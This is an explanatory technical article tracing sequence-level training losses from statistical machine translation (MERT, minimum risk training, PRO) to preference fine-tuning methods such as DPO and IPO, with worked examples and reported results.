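# Sequence-Level Training Losses in Machine Translation and Their Return in Preference Fine-Tuning

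## What is a sequence-level loss, and what do the translation and preference versions share?

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce a loss, which measures how badly the model does on the training data. In most training, the loss is a sum of penalties for individual tokens. A sequence-level loss instead depends on complete outputs, such as whole translations or answers, and falls when the model gives higher scores to the better ones.

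Machine translation researchers developed most of the known forms of sequence-level losses from 2003 on, because they wanted to train their systems directly on translation quality. From 2022 on, losses of nearly the same form appeared in preference fine-tuning, the stage at which developers adjust a language model towards answers that people like better. The two groups used different models, quality measures and terms, but their losses share a basic construction, which starts from how a model assigns a probability to a whole output.

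### From token probabilities to a sequence score

Given an input x, the model computes a probability for every token that could come first. Once a first token is in place, it computes a probability for every token that could come second, and so on until it produces an end marker. The product of the probabilities of the chosen tokens is the probability of the whole output y. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

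log P(y | x) = log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | y₁, x) + … + log P(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁, x)

This sum is the usual *sequence score*. Every term is negative, so each additional token lowers the total, which puts long outputs at a disadvantage. A common correction is *length normalisation*, which divides the total by the number of tokens. In *Classical Structured Prediction Losses for Sequence to Sequence Learning*, Edunov, Ott and colleagues (2017) compared older losses on neural networks and normalised all their sequence scores this way to make outputs of different lengths comparable.

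A model can score any output, but there are too many possible outputs to score them all and pick the highest. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) point out in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* that with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more possible translations of up to 20 tokens than atoms in the observable universe. Systems therefore either sample tokens according to their probabilities or use beam search, which keeps only a handful of the highest-scoring partial outputs at each step.

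### What likelihood training leaves out

The standard way to train such a model is likelihood training. The data pair each input with one human-written output, and the loss is minus the log probability of that output. At each position, the trainer gives the model the correct text so far and adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the correct next token. Models learn to write fluently this way, and neither field proposes to abandon it. But the procedure never compares two whole outputs for the same input.

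This might not matter if the training set held many outputs for every input, with the good ones more frequent than the poor ones, because the model's probabilities would then come to reflect quality. But most datasets hold a single target per input, as Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2022) observe in *Calibrating Sequence Likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation*. The model learns that this output is likely, and how it ranks all the others depends on how it generalises.

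Another gap is that in training the model continues correct, human-written text, but in use it continues its own output, including any mistakes, so errors can build up. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) named this *exposure bias* in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*. It is unclear how much this matters for text. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) reports that errors accumulated rapidly in a small language model trained on reasoning text from larger ones. *Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens* (2025) found a considerable loss of quality with audio tokens, but cites earlier evidence that text models may suffer little.

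Finally, the loss ignores the *judge*, which is whatever ultimately rates the outputs, whether an automatic metric, a person or another model. Suppose two models both give the correct next word a probability of 0.6, but one puts the remaining 0.4 on a good synonym and the other puts it on nonsense. Their likelihood losses at that position are identical. Training directly on the judge's rating would address this, but the metrics that Ranzato and colleagues had in mind are not differentiable, so there is no gradient to follow.

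The resulting scores can rank whole outputs very badly, as Stahlberg and Byrne showed by finding a way to compute the highest-scoring translation exactly. Adding a token can only lower a translation's score, so their search can abandon any partial translation that already scores below a known complete one. They ran it on 2,169 English sentences with a standard English–German model, and for 51.8% of them the highest-scoring translation was empty. Translation quality on the BLEU metric (explained below) was 2.1 with exact search and 30.3 with ordinary beam search. Beam search did better because it failed to find the top-scoring output for more than half of the sentences.

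The problem persisted in larger general-purpose models. In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) ran the same kind of search on LLaMA-7B, which has seven billion weights, and found that the empty output was the most probable one for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts. The figure was 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, two versions of the model trained further on instructions and answers.

Yoshida and colleagues also argue that a bad top output does not prove that the model is bad. Suppose an input has 20 equally good translations, but a fraction ε of the training examples have one of 10 junk outputs instead. A perfect model of these data still ranks a good translation first as long as ε is below 1/3. If the task is instead to write an abstract for a scientific paper, and 2¹⁰⁰ abstracts are acceptable, the probability of a good output is divided among so many abstracts that ε has to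 stay below about 8 × 10⁻³⁰. The empty translations are therefore evidence about the very top of the distribution, and a model could fail there while ranking ordinary candidates sensibly.

The evidence is milder for ordinary candidates. In *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs*, Wu, Lei and Monz (2025) measured how well translation models' probabilities agreed with expert ratings of English–German translations. The rank correlation was about 0.52 to 0.54 (1 would be perfect agreement) for models with varying amounts of fine-tuning, and going from 7 to 13 billion weights barely changed it. Beam search also gave worse translations than drawing ten samples and choosing one with a separate quality model. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) finds that more probable answers are often more correct across a whole dataset, but not consistently so among responses to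 the same prompt, which are what a sequence-level loss compares. Among those responses, probability is a useful signal only if the model is already accurate enough at the task.

### The older model: a weighted sum of features

The first sequence-level losses in translation were not for neural networks at all. Statistical translation systems used a *log-linear model*, in which the score of a candidate translation is a weighted sum of features:

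score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₘhₘ

Each h is a number computed from the input and the candidate, and each w is a weight. *Optimization for Statistical Machine Translation* (Neubig and Watanabe, 2016) lists the usual features: how often the phrases in the candidate translate those in the input, how fluent the candidate is according to a separate language model, how much it reorders the input, and how many words it has. To get probabilities, one exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total over all candidates considered, which is why the name includes "log".

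Builders of these systems first extracted phrase translations and their frequencies from a large body of translated text, up to tens of millions of sentences. They then used a separate set of around a thousand sentences to choose the weights. This second step was called *tuning*, and it was where they used sequence-level losses. A system could have very few weights. For example, *Tuning as Linear Regression* (Bazrafshan, Chung and Gildea, 2012) used nine features.

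A neural model has no such list of features. One network with millions or billions of weights computes the probability of each token from the entire input and everything written so far. The review *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) stresses that it makes none of the statistical systems' independence assumptions, which makes it a much better scorer but rules out their more sophisticated search methods. The network also has no single weight that controls length. Still, a loss that needs only a score for each candidate can work with either kind of model, so Edunov and colleagues could apply losses from the linear era to neural networks with little change.

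### The recipe

The translation and preference versions share the same three steps. The first is to gather a *candidate set*, which is several outputs for one input. A judge then rates these outputs. Finally, training applies a loss to their sequence scores to bring the scores closer to agreement with the judge's ratings.

Most of the translation work scored outputs with BLEU, a metric that compares a system's output with a human translation. For each length from one to four words, BLEU computes the share of the output's word sequences that also occur in the human translation, then takes the geometric mean of the four shares. This mean alone would favour systems that write only the few words they are most likely to get right, so BLEU adds a brevity penalty, which leaves an output half as long as the human translation with only about 37% of its score. BLEU is computed over a whole test set.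 A single sentence often has no matching four-word sequence, which would make its score zero, so researchers who need a score per sentence use BLEU+1, which adds one to the counts for sequences of two or more words. Subtracting the score from 1 gives a *task cost*, which is higher for worse outputs.

The candidates usually come from the system itself. In the standard loop that Neubig and Watanabe describe, the system translates the tuning sentences with its current weights and keeps a k-best list for each sentence, containing its k highest-scoring translations. It adds these to the lists from earlier rounds, chooses new weights that reduce the loss on the merged lists, and repeats the process. The older lists limit overcorrection. If all the translations in one round are much too short, optimising on that round alone may push the weights towards extremely long ones.

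Candidate sets have become much smaller over the years. Bazrafshan and colleagues had 1,500 candidates per sentence, Edunov and colleagues generally had 16, and preference data typically come in pairs. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard format as an input with one preferred and one rejected output, which come either from the starting model or from human annotators.

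The main difference is how outputs are judged. Once someone has translated a sentence, a translation metric can score any new candidate immediately, with no further human work. But because the metric relies on that one translation, it gives good paraphrases lower scores. Preference fine-tuning needs no correct answer. It relies on people saying which of two outputs they prefer, and each choice covers only those two. Judging new candidates requires either more annotation or a model that predicts which outputs annotators would choose.

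Such a predictor is called a *reward model*. It takes an input and an output and returns one number, the reward, which should be higher for outputs that people prefer. It is usually a language model with its last layer changed to produce a single value instead of token probabilities. Once trained, it can rate any number of new candidates, as BLEU can, but it may be wrong about outputs unlike those the annotators saw.

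The link between rewards and human choices is usually the *Bradley–Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers output A to output B as the logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change it. To train a reward model, developers adjust its weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula.

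The two kinds of judge overlap. In SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration), Zhao and colleagues rated candidates by their similarity to a human-written target, as translation researchers had done, but they compared the model's internal representations rather than words. Wu and colleagues trained translation models against CometKiwi, a learned metric that rates a translation without comparing it to a human one, much as a reward model for translation would.

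### Three candidates for one input

One invented example illustrates all the losses discussed later. A model has produced three candidates for one input, and a judge has given each a task cost.

| Candidate | Tokens | Log probability | Per token | Task cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | −10 | −1.0 | 0.2 |
| B | 5 | −6 | −1.2 | 0.5 |
| C | 20 | −16 | −0.8 | 0.7 |

The order by total log probability is B, A, C. B's total is 4 higher than A's, which makes B about 55 times as probable as A. The order by log probability per token is C, A, B, and the judge's order is A, B, C.

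Neither score ranks the best output, A, first. The total score orders two of the three pairs correctly (A over C and B over C) but puts B above A. Length normalisation corrects that pair but moves C, the worst candidate, to the top, so the per-token score orders only one pair correctly (A over B). A sequence-level loss has to raise A relative to the others on whichever score it uses, and the choice of score determines which pairs need correcting.

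### Five families of loss

The most literal loss, direct error, is the cost of the highest-scoring candidate. B has the highest total score, so the loss is 0.5. It stays at 0.5 as A's score rises, then drops to 0.2 when A's score passes B's. Because of these jumps, the loss has no useful gradient, so MERT (minimum error rate training, from 2003) searches over a few weights instead. That search is impractical for a large neural network. Expected risk smooths out the jumps by averaging the costs of all candidates, weighted by their probabilities under the model.

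The other families use differences between scores. A margin loss falls to zero once the better output outscores the worse one by a set margin. A pairwise logistic loss treats each pair as a yes-or-no question, and it shrinks as the better output's lead grows but never reaches zero. PRO (pairwise ranking optimization), a translation method from 2011, has this form. DPO (direct preference optimization) does too, but it measures how far the lead has changed from that of a frozen copy of the starting model. A pairwise squared loss sets a target for the lead and penalises leads above or below it. Bazrafshan and colleagues used the difference in BLEU+1 as the target, whereas IPO (identity preference optimization) uses a fixed number.

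| Loss family | Translation example | Preference-era example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct error | MERT | None in common use |
| Expected risk | Minimum risk training (MRT) | The reward loss in SLiC |
| Margin | Max-margin loss of Edunov and colleagues | The rank loss in SLiC |
| Pairwise logistic | PRO | DPO |
| Pairwise squared | Linear regression of Bazrafshan and colleagues | IPO |

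## How did translation systems first tune on quality directly?

Before 2003, builders of statistical translation systems chose the weights of their log-linear models by maximising the likelihood of good translations, hoping that this would also improve the metric. In *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation*, Och (2003) instead searched for the weights whose top-scoring translations do best on the metric itself. This method, MERT, minimises the direct error loss, which has no useful gradient because it changes in jumps as the weights change. But if the model is linear and the weights move along a straight line, one can calculate exactly where each jump occurs.

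### One line search

Start from the current weights w and fix a direction d, which is a list of how much each weight changes per step. After moving a distance g, the weights are w + gd, and a candidate with features h has the score

score(g) = w·h + g(d·h)

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The first term is the candidate's score under the current weights, and d·h is a fixed slope. Every candidate's score is therefore a straight line in g. In the simplest case, the direction changes a single weight, and the slope is just the value of that feature.

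Suppose a log-linear model currently gives A, B and C the scores 2, 3 and −2, and the search varies only the weight of a length feature. The feature counts tokens above or below 10, in units of five, so it is 0 for A (10 tokens), −1 for B (5 tokens) and 2 for C (20 tokens). The three lines are

A = 2, B = 3 − g, C = 2g − 2

| Value of g | Top candidate | Task cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 1 | B | 0.5 |
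| Between 1 and 2 | A | 0.2 |
| Above 2 | C | 0.7 |

The lines for B and C also cross, at g = 5/3, but they score only 4/3 there and A scores 2, so the crossing doesn't affect the system's output. Only the highest line at each value of g matters. The chain of highest segments is called the *upper envelope*, and *Lattice-based Minimum Error Rate Training for Statistical Machine Translation* (Macherey, Och and colleagues, 2008) gives a fast way to find it. The method sorts the lines by slope, starts at the far left, where the line with the lowest slope is on top, and sweeps right, discarding any line that is never the highest. Sorting takes most of the time, so even long candidate lists take little compute.

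The search then picks any value between 1 and 2, since they all give the same error on these candidates. *Minimum Error Rate Training and the Convex Hull Semiring* (2013) mentions the midpoint as one recommended choice. Here that is 1.5, which is well away from the jumps in error at 1 and 2.

With more sentences, the search finds each sentence's envelope separately and adds up the errors. Suppose a second sentence's top candidate has an error of 0.3 below g = 1.6 and 0.6 above it. The total error is then 0.8 below 1, 0.5 between 1 and 1.6, 0.8 between 1.6 and 2, and 1.3 above 2. The best interval has shrunk to 1–1.6.

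The search needs a small change for BLEU, because the BLEU score of a test set isn't the average of its sentences' scores. For each interval, the search adds up the sentences' counts (matching word sequences, total word sequences, and lengths) and computes BLEU once from the totals. This gives the exact corpus-level score for the listed candidates.

Only candidates that reach the envelope need to be rated. *Minimum Error Rate Training and the Convex Hull Semiring* reports that this leaves so few ratings that researchers found it feasible to ask people for judgements during the search. MERT therefore does not require an automatic metric.

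### The full procedure

A single line search improves the weights in one direction, using one set of candidates. Full training wraps it in two loops:

1. Translate the tuning sentences with the current weights and keep a k-best list for each.
2. Run a line search in each of several directions, usually one per weight, and move along the direction that reduces the error most. Repeat from the new point until no direction helps.
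3. Do the same from a number of random starting points and keep the best weights found.
4. Translate the tuning sentences again with these weights, merge the new lists into the old ones and go back to step 2. Stop when the lists no longer change and the search leaves the weights where they are.

Step 4 is necessary because the line search covers only the candidates on the lists. For the first sentence alone, the search chose g = 1.5. Suppose there is also a 25-token translation D, with cost 0.9 and score 3g − 2.25. Under the original weights D scored −2.25, just below C, so it missed the three-best list. At g = 1.5 it scores 2.25 and beats A. The system now outputs D, which is worse than any of the three original candidates, although the line search predicted a cost of 0.2. Once D is on the merged list, A scores highest only when g is between 1 and about 1.42, so the next search chooses a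 value in that range.

### Och's Chinese–English experiment

Och trained a Chinese–English system on seven different criteria and scored every version on several metrics. One criterion was the older likelihood training. The others were BLEU, NIST (a relative of BLEU that gives more credit for rarer word sequences), two error rates, and a smoothed version of each error rate. Word error rate is the number of word insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the output into a human translation, as a percentage of its length. The second error rate ignores word order. Four of the seven systems had these test results:

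| Trained on | Word error rate (lower is better) | BLEU (higher is better) | NIST (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Likelihood | 68.0 | 11.3 | 5.76 |
| Word error rate | 68.3 | 13.5 | 6.28 |
| BLEU | 76.1 | 17.2 | 6.66 |
| NIST | 73.3 | 16.4 | 6.80 |

Training on BLEU gave the best BLEU score, 5.9 points above likelihood training, and training on NIST gave the best NIST score. But the BLEU-trained system had the worst word error rate of the four, almost 8 points higher than the system trained on word error rate. Part of the difference came from length, since the systems trained on word error rate and likelihood produced shorter translations.

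Word error rate is an exception to the pattern, because likelihood training did slightly better on it than training on word error rate itself. Och plausibly attributed this to the targets used in likelihood training. The system often could not produce the human translation, so the target was a *pseudo-reference*, the candidate output with the smallest edit distance to the human translations. That distance is nearly the same as word error rate, so the likelihood system was partly trained on that metric too.

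The smoothed error rates, which average the errors of several candidates according to their probabilities, gave almost the same results as the unsmoothed ones. Smoothing could improve little when there were so few weights to set, but it mattered more once researchers wanted a gradient.

The experiment showed that the training criterion strongly affects which metric a system does well on. Every score came from an automatic metric, so the results cannot show which system people would prefer.

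### Larger candidate sets

In practice, the problem with candidate D could be severe. When Macherey and colleagues tuned a Chinese–English system with 50-best lists, the first round of training lowered its BLEU score by more than 27 points. The new weights worked very well for the listed candidates but very badly for all others. Training recovered the lost points by the fifth round, but Macherey and colleagues argue that the drop still did harm because it influenced the final weights more than the sensible starting weights did.

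Macherey and colleagues addressed this by searching over a *lattice*, a graph in which each edge carries a phrase and each path from start to finish is a complete translation. Translations share edges, so a graph of modest size can hold a huge candidate set, in this case equivalent to a list of more than 2 × 10²⁷ translations. Their algorithm finds the envelope without listing them. At each node, it keeps the envelope of all partial translations that end there, merging the envelopes from incoming edges. Following an edge adds the same line to each partial translation, which does not change their order, so any that fall below the envelope can be discarded permanently. The final envelope has at most as many segments as the lattice has edges.

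With lattices, the first-round loss was under 0.5 BLEU points and training reached its best result in five rounds. The researchers ran 25 rounds for the comparison with ordinary k-best lists. On unseen test sets, lattice training gave higher BLEU scores than k-best lists did for the translations with the highest model score, at 43.7 against 42.8 for Arabic–English, 37.6 against 35.1 for English–Chinese and 27.6 against 27.0 for Chinese–English. On the tuning data, only Arabic–English improved noticeably. So the k-best lists were good enough for fitting the tuning set, and the larger candidate set mainly helped the weights generalise.

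Chung and Galley (2012), in *Direct Error Rate Minimization for Statistical Machine Translation*, stopped using stored candidates. For each setting their search tried, they retranslated the tuning sentences and scored the results with the metric. This measures the true error, including the effect of translations that the system fails to find. Because retranslating is slow, they translated 50 sentences at a time and abandoned a setting once a statistical test showed it was significantly worse than the best so far.

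Chung and Galley's search could also tune settings that are not weights in the linear model, such as how many words the system may skip when reordering a sentence. Its best configuration also tuned how the system penalises long jumps and how it estimates the score of the words still to be translated. This configuration beat MERT by 0.27 BLEU points for Arabic, 0.31 for Korean and 0.35 for Farsi, all into English. When both methods tuned the same parameters, the better of Chung and Galley's two search procedures was ahead by only about 0.1 points. Most of the gain therefore came from tuning the extra settings rather than from measuring the true error.

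### Why MERT did not scale

Each line search is exact, but the full procedure can still miss the best weights. The error is constant within regions of weight space and jumps at their borders, and it has many local minima. Galley and Quirk (2011), in *Optimal Search for Minimum Error Rate Training*, point out that the best point may not lie on any line the search tries.

Galley and Quirk also built a method that finds the best weights for a fixed set of candidate lists. It goes through combinations of one candidate per sentence, from the lowest total error upwards, and uses linear programming to test whether any single set of weights ranks every candidate in the combination first in its list. The first combination to pass is the optimum. The running time grows manageably with the length of the lists and the number of weights, but exponentially with the number of sentences. A set of 1,000 sentences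 with 100 candidates each has 10²⁰⁰⁰ combinations. The method discards most of them early, but Galley and Quirk still needed an approximate version for tuning sets of that size. That version did better than Och's algorithm on a 2010 evaluation task, which suggests that the ordinary search was missing weights that gave better translations.

A linear model cannot rank some good candidates first, even if the search for its weights is perfect. Galley and Quirk illustrate this with five candidates and two features. The candidate with the lowest error, 0.41, has feature values that lie between those of the others, so no choice of weights ranks it first. The best candidate that a linear model can select has an error of 0.43.

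Because the search starts from random points, it also gives different answers on different runs. Clark, Dyer and colleagues (2011), in *Better Hypothesis Testing for Statistical Machine Translation*, measured this variation by tuning two Chinese–English systems 300 times each and two German–English systems 50 times each. For the first Chinese–English system, BLEU had a standard deviation of 0.2 on the tuning data and 0.5 on the test data, even though the software tried 20 random starting points in every round. Two runs of the same system would typically differ by about half a point on the test set. The larger spread on test data is a sign of overfitting, since weights that looked equally good in tuning performed differently on new text.

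This made small improvements hard to verify. The two German–English systems differed by 0.2 BLEU points on average, but comparing one run of each could give a p-value of 0.95 or 0.003, depending on which system happened to get a good run. Clark and colleagues recommended tuning at least three times, and more often for subtle effects. By that standard, the gains of about 0.3 points that Chung and Galley reported are modest, though the improvement in all three languages supports them.

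The most serious limit was the number of weights the method could tune. Macherey and colleagues used 20 to 30 features. Each extra weight adds another line search to every pass, and the basic method doesn't penalize extreme weights, so it overfits when there are many weights to tune. When the initial weights already work well, one remedy Macherey and colleagues recommend is a small bonus for leaving a weight at its initial value. For much the same reason, preference fine-tuning often adds an *anchor term*, a likelihood or divergence term that keeps the model close to what it learned earlier.

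For a neural network with seven billion weights, a pass over every weight would take seven billion line searches. The geometry also fails, because a network's scores are not linear in its weights. Along a given direction they trace curves, and two curves may cross many times. Macherey and colleagues note that their limit on the size of the envelope would not hold even for quadratic scores.

### What later losses kept

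Later sequence-level losses kept the idea that the scoring method defines the objective. Och's table is early evidence that the choice of scoring method matters. His algorithm needed only a score for each candidate, so one could change the scoring method without changing the rest. Later losses also usually kept MERT's practice of drawing candidates from the model itself. Many refreshed the candidates as the model changed, although standard DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs.

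Later methods replaced MERT's exact line search with expected risk, margin or pairwise losses. These all give a gradient or something close to one, so a single step can adjust every weight. This made much larger feature sets practical, first in linear systems, where PRO became a common replacement for MERT, and then in neural networks.

Most of them also dropped the corpus-level metric. Gradient training usually processes a few sentences at a time, and a pairwise loss compares two outputs for the same sentence, so both need a separate score for each output. BLEU+1 provides one, but it differs from the corpus-level score that MERT optimised. Suppose the human translations of two sentences have 10 words each, and a system's outputs have 8 and 12. Corpus BLEU compares the total lengths, 20 and 20, and applies no brevity penalty. A sentence-level score with the same penalty lowers the first output's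 score by 22% and doesn't raise the second's to compensate.

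## How does minimum risk training work, and what became of it?

*Minimum Risk Annealing for Training Log-Linear Models* (Smith and Eisner, 2006) replaced the error that MERT minimizes directly with *risk*, the average error of the candidate translations, weighted by their probabilities. Risk has a gradient.

### Smoothing, then sharpening

Och had already tried a similar average and found that it made almost no difference. Smith and Eisner's new idea was to change the amount of smoothing during training. They raised each candidate's probability to a power γ and rescaled the results to add up to 1. When γ is 0, all candidates have equal weight, and the risk in the running example is the plain average of the three costs, 0.467. When γ is 1, the weights are the model's own probabilities, so B gets 98% of the weight and the risk is 0.495. As γ grows, the risk approaches 0.5, which is the cost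 of B and the error that MERT would measure.

Training starts with a low γ, which smooths the surface and makes it easier to pass over bad local minima. It then raises γ in steps, continuing each time from the weights it has reached. In a log-linear model, doubling γ has the same effect as doubling every weight, so an optimiser could cancel the smoothing by scaling the weights up. To prevent this, Smith and Eisner added a bonus for spreading probability evenly over the candidates and gradually reduced the bonus during training.

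Smith and Eisner tested the method on translation into English from three languages, tuning eight weights on 200 sentences per language. Compared with MERT, BLEU rose from 10.3 to 16.4 for Finnish, from 26.2 to 27.3 for French and from 20.9 to 21.3 for German. Their significance test accounted for the choice of test sentences but not for random variation between tuning runs. Clark and colleagues later found that two MERT runs typically differ by about half a point, so the German gain could be chance, but the Finnish gain is far too large. The new method did not always beat MERT on the tuning data, so Smith and Eisner concluded that its main advantage was better generalisation. It tuned the weights using several good candidates per sentence instead of just one.

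### The objective for neural networks

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, applied the same idea to neural translation models under the name minimum risk training, or MRT. For an input x, the risk is

R = Σ P(y | x) · cost(y)

where the sum runs over every possible translation y. There are far too many translations to add up, so Shen and colleagues sampled a small candidate set S and redistributed the probability within it:

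Q(y) = P(y | x)^α / Σ P(y′ | x)^α

Here the sum covers only the candidates y′ in S. The loss for this input is then the average cost under Q:

L = Σ Q(y) · cost(y)

The number α controls how sharply Q favours the most probable candidates. It serves the same purpose as Smith and Eisner's γ but stays fixed during training.

One training step for one input goes as follows:

1. Put the human translation in the candidate set.
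2. Sample a translation from the current model, up to a length limit. Add it to the set unless it is already there. Do this k times.
3. Compute the cost of every candidate with the metric.
4. Compute Q from the model's probabilities, and the loss from Q and the costs.
5. Adjust the weights in the direction that lowers the loss.

Confident models often sample the same translation repeatedly, so k samples can yield fewer than k different candidates. Shen and colleagues found it inefficient to keep sampling until they had k different ones.

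### Which candidates go up and which go down

The gradient shows what MRT does to each candidate. Write s(y) for log P(y | x), so that Q(y) is exp(α·s(y)) divided by the total over the set. If s(y) rises slightly, Q(y) rises at the rate αQ(y)(1 − Q(y)), and the share of every other candidate y′ falls at the rate αQ(y)Q(y′). Multiplying these changes by the costs and adding them up gives

∂L/∂s(y) = α · Q(y) · (cost(y) − mean cost)

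The mean cost under Q is the loss L. Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the probability of candidates whose cost is below the mean and lowers the probability of those above it. The gradient uses only the metric's value for each candidate, so the metric does not need to be differentiable. Adding a constant to every cost does not change the gradient, so the cost Shen and colleagues used, minus a smoothed sentence-level BLEU score, gives the same gradient as 1 minus that score.

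The table shows the calculation for the running example with two values of α. The "push" is the negative of the gradient, so a positive number means that training pushes the candidate's log probability up.

| Candidate | Cost | Q (α = 0.1) | Push (α = 0.1) | Q (α = 1) | Push (α = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.2 | 0.33 | +0.0078 | 0.02 | +0.0053 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.49 | −0.0031 | 0.98 | −0.0053 |
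| C | 0.7 | 0.18 | −0.0047 | 0.00004 | −0.00001 |

With α = 0.1, the loss, which is the mean cost, is about 0.44. A's cost is below that, so training raises A's probability and lowers those of B and C. It pushes C down harder than B, despite C's smaller share of the probability, because C's cost is much further above the mean. With α = 1, C has so little probability that training hardly pushes it down, although it is the worst candidate.

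The pushes add up to zero for any α, which matters for the falling likelihoods discussed later. They describe only how the loss acts on each score separately. The same network weights produce all three scores, so the actual changes in probability can differ from the pushes.

In practice, α has to be very small. Shen and colleagues got their best results with 0.005; 0.1 lowered BLEU sharply, and 0.0001 was also worse. At 0.005, the three candidates in the example have shares of 0.334, 0.341 and 0.325. The mean is then nearly a plain average, and how strongly training raises or lowers a candidate's probability depends almost entirely on its cost. The length normalisation that Edunov and colleagues used also flattens Q.

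Edunov and colleagues also left the human translation out of the candidate set. They found that including it could destabilise training, because the model learned to give low probabilities to nearly everything and a slightly higher one to the human translation. This happens partly because the human translation has the lowest possible cost, so including it lowers the mean cost in the gradient, and training then reduces the probability of many of the model's own reasonable outputs.

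### Large gains at first, smaller ones later

Shen and colleagues started from a recurrent network already trained to maximize likelihood, then continued training it with MRT, using 100 samples per sentence. Increasing this to 200 brought little improvement.

| Language pair | Training sentences | BLEU, likelihood | BLEU, MRT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese–English (average of five test sets) | 2.56 million | 31.8 | 38.1 |
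| English–French | 12 million | 29.9 | 31.3 |
| English–German | 4 million | 16.5 | 18.0 |

Two people also compared translations of 100 Chinese sentences without knowing which system had produced them. They preferred the MRT translation in about 54% of cases and the one from likelihood training in about 23%, so the gain appeared in human judgments as well as in the metric.

The Chinese–English gain is unusually large. Shen and colleagues suggested that this was partly because the Chinese data had four human translations per sentence, while the other two language pairs had one, and partly because Chinese and English are less closely related. The starting model probably mattered too. In 2020, Wang and Sennrich (discussed below) started from a newer architecture that already scored 34.7 on a German–English task, and MRT added only 0.5. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* notes that reinforcement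 learning, the broader family of methods that train a model on rewards for its own outputs, had difficulty improving stronger systems.

Shen and colleagues found that training on a metric did not always give the best score on that metric, whereas in Och's experiments it mostly had. They trained on three metrics in turn, and training on sentence-level BLEU gave the best or joint-best score on all three. Training on TER, an edit-based error rate, gave a slightly worse TER than training on BLEU did, and a slightly lower BLEU than the likelihood model's. They attribute this to training on sentence scores but evaluating on corpus scores, a mismatch that MERT did not have.

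### Does it optimise the right thing?

*On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Choshen, Fox and colleagues, 2019) makes two main criticisms. One is that MRT does not minimise the true risk, because its loss depends only on how probability is divided among the outputs in a sample, whereas the true risk depends on how it is divided among all possible outputs.

Choshen and colleagues proved the point with a model that has three outputs, a, b and c, with probabilities θ, 2θ² and 1 − θ − 2θ² and rewards 1, 0 and 0.5. The expected reward is highest at θ = 0.25, but MRT with two samples per step settles at about 0.295. The proof is correct, but MRT loses very little reward in this example, with an expected reward of about 0.5605 compared with a maximum of 0.5625. They note that writing the parameter in other ways can put the two points arbitrarily far apart,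 but a larger distance between parameter values does not by itself mean a larger loss of reward.

They also question where the gains come from, mainly for REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning method that samples an output and raises its log probability in proportion to its reward. If all rewards are positive, every update pushes up the probability of the sampled output, which is usually one that was already likely. The distribution can therefore become more peaked even if the rewards carry no information.

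Choshen and colleagues tested this on German–English translation. REINFORCE raised the score from 30.31 to 30.73 with a BLEU-based reward, and to 30.72 when every output received a reward of 1. In simulations, REINFORCE failed to move the correct token to first place within 100,000 steps unless the token had started in second place. When the real system did not rank the correct token first, it ranked it fourth or lower about half the time, so REINFORCE seemed unable to correct most of the system's serious errors.

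The constant-reward result does not carry over to MRT, because if every candidate has the same cost, each cost equals the mean and the gradient is exactly zero. Choshen and colleagues tested MRT only in simulation. They saw little sharpening but found the same difficulty in promoting tokens that started in third place or below.

In reply, Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) argued in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* that the earlier test had left the model little to learn. They trained German–English models with rewards from either the same dataset as the original training or a different domain. The rewards were BLEU scores, and the model never saw the human translations used to compute them. "Policy gradient" in the table is their version of REINFORCE.

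| Training | BLEU, same domain | BLEU, new domain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1 | 20.4 |
| Policy gradient, constant reward | 34.1 | 20.4 |
| Policy gradient | 34.2 | 22.6 |
| Policy gradient, average reward subtracted | 34.4 | 24.5 |
| MRT, five samples | 34.7 | 27.1 |

In the new domain, the constant reward sharpened the distribution more than any other method but did not improve translation quality. Real rewards helped a lot, and subtracting the average reward helped further because it let training make bad outputs less likely. MRT gained 6.7 points without training on human translations, about three quarters of the gain from ordinary fine-tuning on them. Part of its lead over policy gradient may come from using five samples per input instead of one. When people provide the ratings, this means they must rate several outputs for every input.

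This is good evidence that the rewards matter when they contain something new. The same-domain column partly supports Choshen and colleagues, because no method gained more than about half a point there. Kiegeland and Kreutzer also accept that MRT's estimate of the risk is biased, but point out that MRT has worked despite this.

### Fewer hallucinations on unfamiliar text

Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, found a benefit of minimum risk training that was largely invisible on ordinary test sets. They trained German–English models on medical text and tested them on software, law, the Koran and film subtitles. The models often hallucinated, writing fluent English unrelated to the input. One translated the German for "We found him" as "Do not pass it", which sounds like a line from a medicine leaflet.

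Two native German speakers rated 500 translations from each system on the unfamiliar domains. MRT, with four samples per sentence, lowered the hallucination rate from 35% to 29% for one starting model and from 33% to 26% for a stronger one. The stronger model's average BLEU on these domains rose from 11.2 to 12.0, while its score on medical text hardly changed (58.9 to 58.8).

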